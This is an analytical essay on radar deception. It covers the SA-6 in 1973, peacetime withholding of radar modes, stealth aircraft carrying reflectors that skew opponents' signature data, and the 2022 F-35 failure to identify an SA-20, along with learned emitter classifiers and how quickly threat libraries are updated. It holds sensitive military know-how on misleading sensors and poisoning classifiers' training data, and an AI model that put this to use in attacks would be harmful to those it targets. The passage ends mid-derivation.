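On 6 October 1973 Egypt and Syria attacked Israel under the protection of Soviet-made air defences. These included the SA-6, a mobile surface-to-air missile that had never been in combat. The missile surprised Israel's strong air force in the first days of the war, as a reserve mode might, so the case is useful for testing whether such surprises come from withholding capabilities in peacetime.

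The CIA's *The 1973 Arab-Israeli War* (1975) reports that Egypt and Syria received 25 SA-6 battalions in 1972 and 1973. The Israelis had spent years developing countermeasures against the older SA-2 and SA-3, and by 1973 the SA-2 posed little threat, but they had no jamming equipment for the SA-6. They also faced so many systems, in so many frequency bands, that no fighter could carry enough equipment to deal with all of them.

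Israeli warning receivers may not have picked up the SA-6 at all. According to an unsigned account on SimHQ, a flight-simulation website, the missile's radar transmitted outside the band that the ALR-36 receiver covered, and crews found a launch very hard to detect. This is weak evidence, and it seems to conflict with the CIA's finding that pilots above 10,000 feet had enough warning of an SA-6 launch to dodge. But that warning could have come from something other than a receiver, as Army Aviation's *Arab ace in the recent 20 day war* mentions Israeli observation helicopters that watched for launches and alerted the attacking aircraft.

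If SimHQ is right about the band, a better library would not have helped, and the remedy would have been new hardware.

#### How many aircraft the missile shot down

*Army Aviation* repeated a Dutch UN observer's early claim that the SA-6 had brought down 30 Israeli aircraft in one day over Syria, which is very hard to believe given the CIA's later count. The CIA put Israeli losses at 109 aircraft for the whole war, and attributed 40 of them to the SA-2, SA-3 and SA-6 together, on both fronts, and 31 to anti-aircraft guns. The Italian Ministry of Defence's *Airpower in 20th Century* gives a total of 102, half of them lost to missiles and 40 to anti-aircraft fire. The CIA's separate figures for the two fronts also add up to 102, so the difference may just be the noncombat aircraft in its larger total. Neither source gives the SA-6's own share.

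Israel lost fewer aircraft per sortie than in the 1967 war. The CIA estimates that Egyptian defences shot down 0.61 aircraft per 100 sorties, less than half the 1967 rate. The missiles mainly forced pilots to fly higher and manoeuvre more, which made their bombing much less accurate.

The first two days were far worse. *The Yom Kippur War* (Doyle, 2016), a study of the war's influence on the US Air Force, reports that Israel lost 14 aircraft in 272 strike sorties over the Golan Heights by the end of 7 October, a loss rate of just over 5 per cent. That day the Israelis attacked the Syrian missile sites in an operation called Dugman. They destroyed one battery and lost six F-4 Phantoms, and ten more returned with heavy damage.

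Doyle's explanation has little to do with radar modes. The Israelis lacked up-to-date positions for the mobile SA-6s, and their electronic warfare helicopters had gone to the Egyptian front. Ground troops also urgently needed air support, so the air force could not follow its plan to concentrate on the missiles first. The U.S. Department of Defense's official history, *Richardson, Schlesinger, and Rumsfeld*, points to the missile's speed and agility, which were enough to catch both of the main Israeli strike aircraft.

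The CIA may have slightly underrated the SA-6. Israel's aircraft loss rate was three times as high over Syria as over Egypt. The CIA ruled out equipment as the reason because both countries had the same types of missiles and guns, and instead blamed the ground battle, which forced Israeli pilots to take greater risks over Syria. But the two countries had different mixtures of those weapons. Syria had 15 SA-6 battalions in a defended area of 1,800 square nautical miles, while Egypt had 10 in an area of 3,700. SA-6s were therefore about three times as dense over Syria, the same ratio as the losses. That could be a coincidence, and the ground battle did put pressure on the pilots, but the SA-6 may also have contributed to the higher loss rate.

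#### New system or withheld mode

The available record does not show that the Soviets, Egyptians or Syrians deliberately withheld an SA-6 mode. Proving that would require evidence that the radar behaved differently in October than in recordings made before the war. The closest evidence is SimHQ's statement that the Israelis knew too little beforehand about the radar's frequencies and the missile's ability to switch between them in flight, but that would also be expected with a recently introduced system. In its discussion of electronic warfare, the CIA stresses the lack of countermeasures and Israeli complacency about Arab progress, and does not mention a change of mode. The SA-6 was most likely a new system that Israel had not prepared for. A better candidate for a real reserve mode is the S-300 signal that an American F-35 could not identify in 2022.

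Egypt did hide where its SA-6s would be in wartime. Until shortly before the war, the units were stationed around airfields some 45 nautical miles west of the Suez Canal. By the time of the attack, they were within five miles of it. The earlier distance alone would not have hidden their radars from a receiver in a high-flying aircraft, but the crews could have kept the radars switched off.

An unknown system leaves the same gap in a library as an unknown mode, but a new system is more likely to be noticed in advance. Israel could have learned from photographs of the vehicles that the SA-6 had arrived, and started work on a jammer without having heard the radar. A reserve mode may not change how a familiar radar looks from the air, so photographs might not reveal it.

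### What a reserve mode costs its owner

Once an enemy has seen a secret weapon in action, he can start preparing for it. The CIA's account of the 1973 war at sea gives an example. In 1967 Egyptian boats fired four Styx anti-ship missiles at the Israeli destroyer *Elath*, hitting it three times and sinking it. Over the next six years the Israeli navy fitted its boats with receivers that detected the Styx search radar, rockets that scattered radar-reflecting strips across the missile's path, and a coating that reduced the boat's own echo. In 1973 Egypt and Syria fired about 50 missiles and hit nothing. The receivers were only part of the reason, since the Arab crews also left their radars on and fired from too far away.

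Axelrod's *The Rational Timing of Surprise* (1979) treats this as a general problem. A spy, a broken code or a new weapon can produce a surprise, but using it risks revealing it, so the owner has to decide whether the present occasion is important enough. A footnote illustrates the decision with a dice game. The figures match a game in which the player pays $3.50 for each roll and can stop after any roll, collecting $3 for every spot showing.

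| The player stops at | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| any roll | $7.00 |
| 2 or more | $7.80 |
| 3 or more | $8.25 |
| 4 or more | $8.00 |
| 5 or more | $6.00 |
| 6 only | −$3.00 |

The best plan is to stop at three or more. A three pays $9, which is more than the $8.25 the player can expect from continuing, while a two pays only $6. Holding out for a six loses money on average because the fees add up. For a reserve mode, the fee represents the chance that a defector or a careless test reveals it, or that the radar goes out of service before a war. An owner who always waits for a more important battle may never use the mode.

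An owner that saves its surprises for important occasions can mislead the listener, because it will behave normally on all the unimportant ones. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent when the stakes become large. A classifier would create the same overconfidence, because it would pass every test on peacetime signals.

Secrecy also interferes with practice. Crews who are forbidden to use a mode within range of foreign receivers have to learn it on a simulator or at a remote range, where they meet fewer of the faults and interfering signals of a real campaign. Egypt's experience with radio in 1973 is a rough parallel. Before the war, the Egyptians sent sensitive messages by landline so that Israel could not intercept them. Once the fighting started, they had to use radio, and the CIA found that their security was often poor. The CIA gives no reason,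 but lack of practice is a plausible one.

The US Air Force instruction required units to track training software and data as well as the operational versions, and had the reprogramming centres create training settings where necessary. These settings could let crews practise without transmitting every signal their equipment could produce, although the instruction does not give this as their purpose.

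Engineers have a similar problem with testing. The Soviet vans that Soohoo described checked missiles because an unchecked missile may fail when it is needed, but even a test by cable let some of the signal escape. An owner who never tests a mode on the air reveals nothing, but may not discover a fault in it until the war.

### Why false signals were rare

In the cases so far, signals were missing from the listener's data or the receiver could not pick them up. Radar owners could also have sent false signals for ELINT collectors to record. The most direct assessment of this possibility is in Richard Wiley's textbook *ELINT*, excerpted on the engineering website GlobalSpec. Wiley describes two ways to spoof a listener in peacetime. An owner could run its radars on a restricted set of parameters and change them in war, or it could set up radar-like transmitters that sent large numbers of pulses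 across a wide band, making collection harder and more expensive.

According to Wiley, such measures had not seemed worth their cost. Radar designers concentrated on meeting performance specifications, and attempts to interfere with or deceive peacetime ELINT were rare. Ordinary noise jamming was an unlikely way to hide a radar from a listener, because it would usually disturb the radar too.

Taken literally, Wiley's judgement about cost applies to restricted settings as well as extra transmitters, which is hard to reconcile with a Joint Chiefs policy on reserve modes. Restricting settings is probably much cheaper. Running a radar in one of its existing modes requires no extra money, though it means losing practice and testing. A network of false transmitters needs equipment, crews and years of operation. Wiley's argument is therefore stronger against misleading emission than against withholding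 modes.

Wiley's extra transmitters would also differ from the patrol boats imagined earlier, because a flood of random pulses makes the data slow and laborious to sort but need not mislead the listener about a particular radar.

Secrecy makes it hard to know how rare such deception was, because a successful deception would have gone unnoticed and a listener who caught one would have had good reason to keep quiet. Wiley's point about cost is stronger because it does not depend on knowing every case. Axelrod gives an opposing argument, which he credits to William R. Harris. If a secret is equally likely to leak in any year, its value falls steadily during a long peace, so its owner has a reason to use it before a war, for example to influence what the other side spends its defence money on. This argument provides a motive for deceiving listeners in peacetime, but no example of anyone doing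 so with a radar.

Wiley attributes the rarity of such deception partly to the nature of peacetime ELINT, which was strategic work and needed a great many people. Presumably this mattered because a false signal had to get past analysts with time to study it, and the reward might be years away. Wiley makes an exception for combat, where deceiving a radar warning receiver has obvious benefits. Soohoo foresaw a computer program that would recognise, sort and classify every signal a station received. If software labels the signals and passes the results to aircraft within minutes, peacetime collection becomes more like combat, and Wiley's judgement about cost may no longer hold.

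## Stealth aircraft flown with radar reflectors in peacetime

Wiley judged that false signals in peacetime cost more than they were worth. The owner of a stealth aircraft can mislead an opponent far more cheaply by fixing a few small reflectors to the airframe, so that it returns a much stronger echo than it would in war. Because the aircraft emits nothing, the data at risk are the opponent's records of how each type of aircraft looks on the opponent's radars, rather than an emitter library.

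### How a small reflector makes an aircraft look large

An object's radar cross-section, σ, measures how strongly it reflects radar. It is the area of an imaginary target that would intercept the radar's energy, scatter all of it equally in every direction, and return the same echo as the object. A metal ball 1.13 metres across has a radar cross-section of one square metre, as long as the radar's wavelength is much shorter than the ball.

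An aircraft's cross-section also depends on its angle to the radar. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Radar Game* describes a hypothetical "bowtie" aircraft whose cross-section from the front and rear is 15 decibels smaller than an untreated aircraft's, or about one-thirtieth the size. Its sides stay conspicuous. Designers achieve such reductions mainly by shaping the aircraft to reflect energy away from the radar. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Science of Stealth*, coatings that turn radar energy into heat contribute only a little, though no aircraft can be truly stealthy without them.

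A Luneburg lens undoes much of this work. It is a ball whose material slows radio waves most at the centre and less and less towards the surface. This gradual change bends the waves from a distant radar so that they come to a focus on the far side. A metal cap there reflects them back through the ball and out towards the radar. EE World's *FAQ on Luneburg lens to increase radar signature* explains the appeal for aircraft: the device is small, fairly streamlined and needs no power. An ideal lens of radius a, seen by a radar of wavelength λ, has a cross-section of

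σ = 4π³a⁴ / λ²

At a wavelength of 3 centimetres, which many fighter and missile-guidance radars use, a lens 11 centimetres across returns as much energy as a target of about 1.25 square metres, which is over 100 times the lens's own area.

Suppose a stealth aircraft has a cross-section of 0.002 square metres from the front, and the lens raises it to 1.25. (Both figures are invented, because the real ones are secret.) The increase is

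1.25 / 0.002 = 625, or 10 log₁₀ 625 ≈ 28 decibels

Business Insider's *This strange mod to the F-35 kills its stealth near Russian defenses* (2024) similarly puts the real increase at "several hundred times", without giving a source.

The lens increases detection range by a smaller factor. Echoes weaken with the fourth power of distance, so the range grows with the fourth root of the target's cross-section. The fourth root of 625 is 5, so a radar that could detect the bare aircraft at 40 kilometres would detect it at 200 with the lens. If the aircraft flew at 900 kilometres an hour, the defenders would have more than 13 minutes' warning with the lens and less than 3 without it. If the defenders relied on the longer range and placed their radars 200 kilometres apart, the bare aircraft could fly through a gap 120 kilometres wide.

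### Which aircraft carry reflectors, and when

The best official evidence concerns the F-117, the US Air Force's first stealth attack aircraft. Air Combat Command's *Pilot Operational Procedures* (1995), a mandatory instruction for its F-117 pilots, prohibited flying the aircraft "stealthed" in any peacetime exercise and required all F-117s to have "RCS enhancers", devices that increase the radar cross-section. It also prohibited pilots from manoeuvring in response to simulated threats. Someone watching an exercise would therefore have seen an exaggerated radar signature and none of the aircraft's defensive tactics.

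The Air Force continued to use radar reflectors on the F-117 after officially retiring it in 2008. It kept some of the jets flying, and The Aviationist's *F-117 Stealth Jets (Fitted With Radar Reflectors) In New Photos From Alaska* (2023) shows them with reflectors at an exercise.

For the F-22 and F-35 fighters, the evidence comes mostly from photographs and journalists. The F-35 normally carries four reflectors, two on top of the fuselage and two underneath, and ground crews can remove them. The Aviationist's *U.S. F-35s Have Flown Patrols Over Eastern Europe Without Radar Reflectors* (2022) lists several flights with and without them, and its *U.S. And Dutch F-35s Have Flown Without Radar Reflectors During First Week* (2022) adds an exercise in Italy. Both articles mention that the F-22 also uses reflectors, but neither lists its flights.

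| Date | Aircraft | Occasion | Reflectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2017 | US Marine Corps F-35Bs | Show of force against North Korea | Fitted |
| January 2018 | US Air Force F-35As | Launch from Kadena, Japan | Absent |
| September 2018 | US Marine Corps F-35Bs | Air strike in Afghanistan | Fitted |
| February 2022 | US Air Force F-35As | Patrol over Poland | Absent |
| November 2022 | Some US and Dutch F-35As | Exercise in Italy | Absent |
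| November 2022 | Italian F-35s | Same exercise | Fitted |

The Polish flight took place on 28 February 2022, four days after Russia invaded Ukraine. The US Air Force released photographs of two F-35As refuelling in the air, and David Cenciotti, the founder of The Aviationist, noticed that the reflectors were missing. He thought this was the first time anyone had spotted an American or allied F-35 near enemy airspace without them. The National Interest's *Were Air Force F-35As Flying Over Eastern Europe in Stealth Mode?* was more cautious, reporting that "at least one" of the jets appeared to lack reflectors. The photographs don't show whether the F-35s carried reflectors during the rest of the deployment. According to Air Force Times' *The USAF sent F-35s to defend NATO. Here's what it learned* (2023), the deployment's job over those months was to collect electronic data.

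According to Cenciotti, the reflectors were off because the jets had to be ready to enter defended airspace. He also concluded that the United States and NATO wanted people to know, since the Air Force had approved the photographs for release. If so, removing the reflectors was both a precaution and a message to Russia.

### Safety or secrecy

Stealth aircraft have an innocent reason to carry reflectors, which is that air traffic controllers need to see them on radar. The aircraft usually carry a transponder, a radio that answers a controller's radar with the aircraft's identity and height, but transponders can fail. Air Combat Command told F-117 pilots to report such a failure at once because the aircraft showed up so poorly on air traffic radar. A pilot who then needed radar guidance to land had to slow down and lower the landing gear to strengthen the echo. Pilots probably wouldn't have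 needed to do this if reflectors had fully solved the problem, so either F-117s sometimes flew without them or the reflectors did too little on air traffic radar.

According to a second-hand account in Army Recognition's *German Air Force testing Hensoldt's Twinvis passive radar*, Lockheed Martin also cited safety in civilian airspace as the reason two F-35s carried lenses at the 2018 Berlin Air Show.

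Official support for the other purpose, hiding the true signature, is less direct. The F-117 instruction let a senior officer waive the exercise restrictions, but only in line with a classification guide, which implies that the restrictions protected secrets. The Air Force has also kept signatures from its own staff. *Inadvertent Tracking of "Sight Sensitive" Objects* (Aftergood, 2006) quotes an instruction at Edwards Air Force Base that forbade people to point tracking sensors at stealth aircraft except for flight safety, but the rule does not mention reflectors. The Aviationist states explicitly, without citing an official, that F-35 reflectors exaggerate the signature to stop an enemy from measuring the true one. Business Insider states as fact that the reflectors make the aircraft visible to air traffic control, but presents denying data to Russia only as a possibility.

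Safety is unlikely to be the only reason for carrying reflectors so consistently, since F-35s flew without them over Poland and at a routine exercise in Italy. Controllers had other ways to follow the aircraft. The day before the Polish photographs, anyone could track an F-35 over Poland on a public website, and The Aviationist's *F-35 Tracking Online As It Flies A Mission Over Poland* (2022) described this as almost certainly deliberate. But the other reason for carrying reflectors could be habit or the lack of any need to hide. Cenciotti gives the lack of need as the reason for the Afghan strike, since the Taliban had no radars to evade.

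### Right label, wrong signature

Suppose an air-defence force near a NATO border records 1,000 F-35 flights. It labels almost all of them correctly, because it can check the labels against transponder signals, known bases and photographs from aviation enthusiasts. But nearly every recording shows the aircraft with its radar reflectors on.

Collecting more recordings makes this worse. If single measurements typically vary by 6 decibels around their average, the average of 1,000 independent measurements is accurate to about 0.2 decibels (6 divided by the square root of 1,000). In the invented example, however, that average is 28 decibels away from the value that matters in war. Because the data set is large, consistent and correctly labelled, an analyst might reasonably trust it more than any other entry.

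A classifier trained on these recordings learns that an F-35 has an echo of about 1.25 square metres. If it relies heavily on echo strength, it may classify an F-35 without reflectors as a bird, because the very small echoes in its training data come from birds. Open-set recognition may not help, because very small echoes are already familiar from that data. Speed could still reveal the mistake, as it did for Igoe in 1942, but only if the radar detects the aircraft often enough to measure its speed. Many radars also discard weak echoes before classification, and a force that set that cut-off using its F-35 recordings would discard the echo of an F-35 without reflectors.

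A silent radar only leaves a gap in the library, so a listener has some chance of recognising its wartime mode as new. Reflectors add misleading examples to the data, which skew what a model learns about an F-35's radar signature. This resembles what machine-learning researchers call clean-label poisoning, where the attacker alters the training examples but every label remains correct. A check for wrong labels would therefore miss the problem in the F-35 data, though it could expose the imaginary patrol boats, which attracted a false label to a signal copied from a real missile-guidance radar.

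The definition of poisoning requires an attacker who wants the model to make errors, so this practice is poisoning in the full sense only if the reflectors are meant to mislead. If they are there only for air traffic control, the problem is distribution shift instead, though the opponent's model would make the same errors. The measurements are accurate in either case, because an F-35 with reflectors does return the recorded echo. The errors come from using those measurements to predict the echo of an F-35 without reflectors.

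### What an opponent can still work out

The reflectors are visible in photographs, so a competent analyst would mark each recording "F-35, reflectors fitted". The data would then not mislead anyone about the aircraft without them, but would contain no examples of it, leaving the opponent in much the same position as if the owner had withheld the signature. The reflectors are therefore most likely to corrupt data when software attaches the labels automatically, for instance from transponder signals, which do not show whether the reflectors are on.

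An observer who knows that an aircraft carries a reflector still can't reliably subtract the reflector's echo. In the example, the bare aircraft supplies on average only 0.16 per cent of the combined echo, while a one-decibel measurement error is about 26 per cent of it. A radar with very fine resolution might separate the reflectors from other parts of the airframe, but the echoes from those parts would still be faint.

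An opponent can instead model the bare aircraft. Photographs show much of the shape, though not the exact coatings or how well the joints hide the gaps between panels. Under the fourth-root rule, a model that is wrong by 10 decibels in either direction changes the predicted detection range by a factor of only 1.8. A defender whose radar would detect the bare aircraft at 40 kilometres might predict anything from 22 to 71 kilometres. That is imprecise, but much closer than the 200 kilometres predicted from the peacetime recordings.

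Real operations give opponents another chance to collect data. In 2018 Lieutenant General VeraLinn Jamieson, the US Air Force's deputy chief of staff for intelligence, called the skies over Syria a "treasure trove" for Russia, as *Russia Has Been Stalking US in Skies Over Syria, General Says* (2018) reported. She was talking about how American forces operate, which reflectors do not hide. Business Insider's *Russia gained a 'treasure trove' of intelligence* suggests that Russia's practice in tracking American jets there, including the F-22, may also have eroded their stealth advantage. That would depend partly on whether the F-22s were carrying reflectors. Even a few recordings of an aircraft without reflectors could be more useful than thousands with them, provided the opponent knew which were which.

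Long-wavelength radars are harder to mislead with reflectors. The lens formula works only when the lens is much larger than the wavelength. Tall King, the Soviet early-warning radar described earlier, had a wavelength of about 1.7 metres, roughly 15 times the width of the lens in the example. At that wavelength, the lens would have added almost nothing to the echo. Stealth shaping also works less well at such wavelengths. According to The Aviationist, radars below 300 megahertz can detect stealth fighters, but only precisely enough to direct other aircraft towards them. An opponent with such radars could collect something close to the true long-wave signature even with the reflectors on, but would still lack the signature at the shorter wavelengths used to guide most missiles.

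The same physics bears on a dispute about passive radar, which uses echoes of existing transmissions, such as radio and television broadcasts, instead of sending out its own. The German company Hensoldt said its TwInvis system had tracked two F-35s leaving the Berlin Air Show, and Lockheed Martin replied with its point about the lenses. C4ISRNET's *Stealthy no more* (2019) reports Hensoldt's answer that the system works with or without reflectors. Hensoldt is the vendor, but its claim is plausible for FM radio, whose wavelength is about 3 metres.

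Tracking an aircraft that takes off from a nearby airfield and flies like an airliner is much easier than guiding a missile, and The War Zone's *No, Passive Radar Isn't Going To Make Stealth Technology Obsolete Anytime Soon* argues that stealth involves many measures besides hiding from radar. But passive radar has since moved closer to use with weapons. HENSOLDT (2026) announced in August that the TwInvis picture was fed into the system directing an air-defence battery during a German exercise.

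An opponent may be able to shoot down a stealth aircraft without knowing its radar signature. Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Two Decades of Stealth*, senior US Air Force officials blame restricted approach routes, press coverage of take-offs from Aviano in Italy, and spies who immediately reported the take-offs. The Serbs could then estimate where the aircraft would be.

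## Russian air defence radar and the F-35 in 2022

The F-35s that patrolled over Poland without reflectors in February 2022 had come to Europe mainly to collect radar signals. Twelve of them, flown by the US Air Force's 388th and 419th Fighter Wings, arrived in Germany eight days before Russia invaded Ukraine and stayed until early May. They did not enter Ukraine, but their receivers could detect air-defence radars there and in Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Lithuania and Poland. Their commander said the F-35 sometimes failed to identify a system that people in the unit could identify.

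Colonel Craig Andrle, who commanded the 388th, described the problem to Air Force Times a year later. His example was an SA-20. NATO uses that name for two versions of the Russian S-300 surface-to-air missile system, the PMU-1 and PMU-2 (Trevithick, 2026, *AI Is Now Helping The F-35 Spot Enemy Air Defenses*). Andrle knew from other intelligence that the SA-20 was there, but his aircraft did not identify it as one because, he said, it was operating "potentially, in a war reserve mode that we haven't seen before".

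The F-35 flagged the object. Personnel updated the data and loaded it back into the aircraft. NATO aircraft could then identify and locate the system.

### What is known and what Andrle inferred

The evidence for the failed identification and the update is one officer's account. The reserve mode is an inference, which Andrle qualified with the word "potentially". Confirming it would take evidence that the radar could already send this signal before the war and that its owner had deliberately avoided transmitting it. A recent software change would have caused the same mismatch, as would a mode that American analysts had recorded years earlier but left out of the mission data file for that region. The latter is possible because Andrle's "we" may mean only the wing. He also told the story in the present tense, as an instance of a general problem, so he may have been describing a typical encounter.

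If Andrle was right, this was a case of withholding, and the library failed in a fairly mild way. Nothing in his account suggests a misleading emission. Nobody has reported that the radar imitated another type, and the wing never formed a false belief about what it was. Andrle did not make clear whether the aircraft displayed "unknown" or another radar's name, but the flag suggests "unknown".

A Russian crew that used a reserve mode against Ukraine would also have exposed it to nearby NATO aircraft, which could record it without taking part in the war.

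Several later versions of the story turned the failure to identify the radar into a failure to detect it, as in the headline of Defence Security Asia's *F-35 Inability to Detect Russian S-300 Frequencies "Alarming"*. Al-Musallh Magazine says Andrle himself flew along the Belarusian border, looked for a system whose position ground controllers in Germany had given him, and failed to detect it "at all". None of those details appears in the interview. EurAsian Times' *Unusual Failure! F-35 Jets Operating In 'Stealth Mode' & Helping Ukraine 'Failed'* keeps Andrle's words but then discusses an S-300 in Kaliningrad, although he did not say where the SA-20 was.

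The aircraft must have detected the radar, because it could not have flagged a signal it had not received. The original article may have led readers to think the radar went undetected, because it introduced the quotation by saying that air defences have "digital ways of evading notice". An aircraft that detects a radar but cannot identify it still has a recording of the signal, which engineers can use to write a new entry in the threat library.

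### How an unknown signal becomes a library entry

The Department of the Air Force's *Electromagnetic Warfare Integrated Reprogramming* (2021) divides the work behind Andrle's update into four processes. The manual was still in use in March 2026, when the Department of the Air Force (2026) issued a supplement to it for one fighter wing.

The first process, detecting the change, starts when analysts flag a mismatch with existing entries or aircrew report a problem after a flight. The reprogramming centre, which writes the aircraft's data, can ask intelligence analysts whether the signal is "a true capability or mode of the threat system", but it starts work without waiting for the answer.

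Engineers next use analysis and laboratory tests to find out what the F-35's equipment would do when it received the signal. They send the affected units a message that describes the problem and suggests an interim tactic. Some units first learn of the change from this message.

Then they alter the data. For the SA-20, they would presumably add a second set of parameters under the same name and keep the old one, because the radar could return to its ordinary mode at any time. They normally check that the new data works with the equipment ground crews use to load it, but in an emergency they send it out first and check afterwards.

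The last process is fielding. The centre distributes the file over a classified network, and a higher command authorises its use. Authorisation does not oblige the wing to use the file, so the wing's commander decides what to load.

The manual's goal is to release an emergency change within 24 hours of the Air Force validating the need for it, and an urgent change within 72 hours. These targets don't include the time spent intercepting the signal and working out that something is wrong.

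### From months towards hours

Vedula and colleagues estimated the length of each step from interviews with the people who did the work. They finished the research in 2021, so the figures roughly describe the system before the Ukraine deployment. Their best case is an emergency change for a single radar, and their worst is a low-priority change that is delayed several times.

| Step in a mission data update | Best case | Typical | Worst case |
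|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept the signal | 24 hours | Days to months | Years |
| Process the recording | Seconds | Seconds | Minutes |
| Analyse the signal | Immediate to 1 hour | 1–4 days | 3 months |
| Distribute and store the result | Minutes | 4 hours | 3 days |
| Gather intelligence on the emitter | Days | 1 month | 6 months |
| Write the new data | Within a week | 6 months | Never, if intelligence is missing |
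| Load it into the aircraft | 48 hours | 72 hours | 18 months, or never |

Without the wait for an interception, the typical times add up to more than seven months, and the best ones to about two weeks. These totals exclude testing, which took six months on average for the F-35. That average seems to apply mainly to changes in the aircraft's own software, since, according to the study, tests of mission data take hours. Most of the steps needed people, and there were too few analysts and test computers, so automating one step would mostly have lengthened the queue at the next.

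Andrle did not say how long the SA-20 update took. If the update reached the aircraft during the deployment, which lasted less than three months, it was faster than usual.

The 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, which the US Air Force created in 2021, has since tried to shorten the update cycle. According to Breaking Defense, its commander, Colonel Josh Koslov, complained in 2023 that F-15s and B-52s received updates once a quarter, and he set a goal of three hours, which he called a "moonshot". By June 2024 he considered the goal within reach, according to *US Air Force says it's on verge of rapid electronic warfare updates* (Losey, 2024). Koslov told C4ISRNet that more than half of the 70 electronic warfare systems his wing dealt with met or beat the goal. Air Combat Command's *Rapid Raven 24-1* describes a wing exercise that began with an emergency request for new mission data on a complex emitter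 nobody had seen before.

It is unclear what the three hours include. Vedula and colleagues started counting at the interception, whereas Koslov's figure may cover only making and sending a file. His successor, Colonel Larry Fenner, wanted fixes to reach units less than three hours after someone discovers a problem, according to DefenseScoop (2024). That target also leaves out the time before the discovery. The F-35 may also be slower than the average system. Late in 2024, its recordings still went after each landing to centres in the United States, where engineers decided whether a change was significant enough for a new file, as Fenner explained in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Spectrum Warfare Wing Boss on the Hunt for Tools to Reprogram F-35*.

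In Breaking Defense's *As EW proliferates, Air Force Spectrum Warfare Wing speeds organic waveform development* (2025), Fenner said that the wing had halved its reprogramming time in some cases. This figure is harder to use because he was talking about waveforms, the signals that American equipment sends to disrupt an enemy, not library entries. European air forces have less capacity to update either. RUSI's *Airborne Electromagnetic Warfare is Critical for NATO's Airpower Edge* argues that they need much more capacity because Russia is adapting its radars faster under the pressure of the war.

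The fastest reported update comes from the F-35's manufacturer. Lockheed Martin (2026) announced in February that, in a test called Project Overwatch, it had flown an F-35 with a learned classifier that gave the pilot its own identification of emitters. Engineers then used an automated tool to label new emitters, retrained the classifier within minutes and loaded it for the next flight. In 2021, writing new data typically took six months.

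Trevithick points out that the total time, including getting the recordings off the aircraft and the new version back on, is unknown. Lockheed Martin also published no accuracy or false-alarm rate, so the test is good evidence of speed at one step but little evidence of whether the answers were right. Two months earlier, Military & Aerospace Electronics' *AI and machine learning take center stage in electronic warfare* (2025) had reported that such tools were still in testing and not yet in full operational use.

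### What learned classifiers can do with a new mode

The F-35's ordinary library can match only signals that somebody has already described. A learned classifier might recognise a new mode as a variant of a known radar. If an SA-20 changes its pulse interval but keeps its frequency band, pulse shape and scan, the classifier may still match it most closely to other SA-20 recordings. This becomes less likely as more features change, and a software-controlled radar can change many at once. The classifier can also mislabel the new mode as a harmless radar that it resembles.

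Hardware faults offer another way to recognise a radar in a new mode, because its owner cannot change them with software. In *BladeSEI*, White, Jones and colleagues (2026) recorded 12 software-defined radios, which are general-purpose transmitters whose signals a program generates. Each radio sent two kinds of radar-like pulse, a plain 10-microsecond pulse and a 50-microsecond pulse that swept across 40 megahertz. The researchers used a neural network to identify which radio had sent each pulse. Its F1 score was above 0.98 on both kinds of pulse when the signal was about 300 times as strong as the noise, but it did little better than guessing when signal and noise were equally strong.

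These first tests used data from a single recording session for both training and testing, and the training data covered all 12 transmitters. They do not show whether a network that has learned a transmitter from one kind of pulse can recognise it from another, as it would have to do to identify a radar in a reserve mode. The data set also includes recordings from a second day and a session with the transmitters at different temperatures, so other researchers can try some harder tests. Even a perfect fingerprint would identify only a particular radar that somebody had recorded before, and it would not tell the crew how to jam the new mode.

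#### Saying "unknown"

If the new mode resembles nothing in the training data, the useful answer is "unknown". Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *ELC*, built a classifier that can express ignorance. It compares a pulse with stored reference points for each type, and the support for a type falls as the distance grows. Whatever support is left over goes to ignorance:

m(type 1) + … + m(type M) + m(ignorance) = 1

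A pulse close to the SA-20's reference points might score 0.9 for SA-20 and 0.05 for ignorance. A pulse far from every reference point might score 0.8 for ignorance. The classifier gives no answer when its uncertainty exceeds a chosen threshold.

Rabie and colleagues tested the method on two sets of synthetic radar pulses, each with five types, and on recordings of drone controllers and other radio devices. When noise was 100 times as strong as the radar signal, refusing the doubtful cases improved the share of correct answers among the rest by up to 46 per cent. This result is encouraging, but it concerns known types in heavy noise. It does not show how well the method would flag a reserve mode, which may be unfamiliar even when its signal is strong and clear.

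*Multi-Domain Supervised Contrastive Learning for UAV Radio-Frequency Open-Set Recognition* (2025) provides a closer test of transmitters missing from the training data, though it uses radio signals from drones, not radar. The system correctly identified 95.12 per cent of signals from known types. At most 4.88 per cent of known signals can therefore have been false alarms, labelled "unknown", and the share was probably lower, since some of the errors will have been confusions between two known types. In one comparison, accuracy on an unknown type ranged from 89.2 to 97.2 per cent.

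Even that rate of false flags could be a burden. Suppose an F-35 with such a classifier meets 2,000 familiar emitters in a week and one radar in a reserve mode. At the 4.88 per cent ceiling, the classifier would raise about 98 false flags as well as the correct one. In 2022 Andrle's wing had other intelligence to show which unidentified signal was important. Without such intelligence, analysts could well start ignoring the flags.

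Engineers can reduce false alarms by making the classifier less likely to answer "unknown", but it then misses more of the real unknowns. *Open Set Wireless Signal Classification* (2023) measured this trade-off on ordinary radio signals. As the threshold rose, the system steadily caught more unknown signals but also rejected more known ones. It was also poor at flagging two broad families of mobile-network signals, presumably because they resembled signals in its training data. By the same reasoning, the hardest reserve mode to flag would be one that resembles a common signal.

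#### Learning during the mission

Project Overwatch retrained its classifier between flights. Karen Haigh, a specialist in the field, describes a more ambitious goal in *FTCN Replay* (2026), a podcast summary in the trade journal JED. She defines a fully "cognitive" system as one that learns from its own actions during the mission, with minimal human supervision. If it met the unidentified SA-20, such a system might group the new pulses, try a jamming technique, check whether the radar lost track of the aircraft, and keep whatever worked.

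Such a system may never learn which radar it faces, because no analyst labels the signal for it. It learns instead from whether its jamming seems to work, and the radar's operators could fake a failure by keeping the beam on the aircraft after the jamming had succeeded. If the story about Malta in 1942 is true, Jones fooled the Germans this way. A machine that has to draw its conclusion in seconds would have less chance than they did to notice the trick.

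### Why speed helps against one deception and not the other

A withheld mode surprises the listener until a new entry reaches the aircraft. Call this update time U. A false signal does its harm between the moment it enters the aircraft's data and the moment somebody exposes it. If exposing it takes a time V from the first interception, then roughly

useful life of a withheld mode = U

useful life of a false signal = V − U, or zero if U is longer than V

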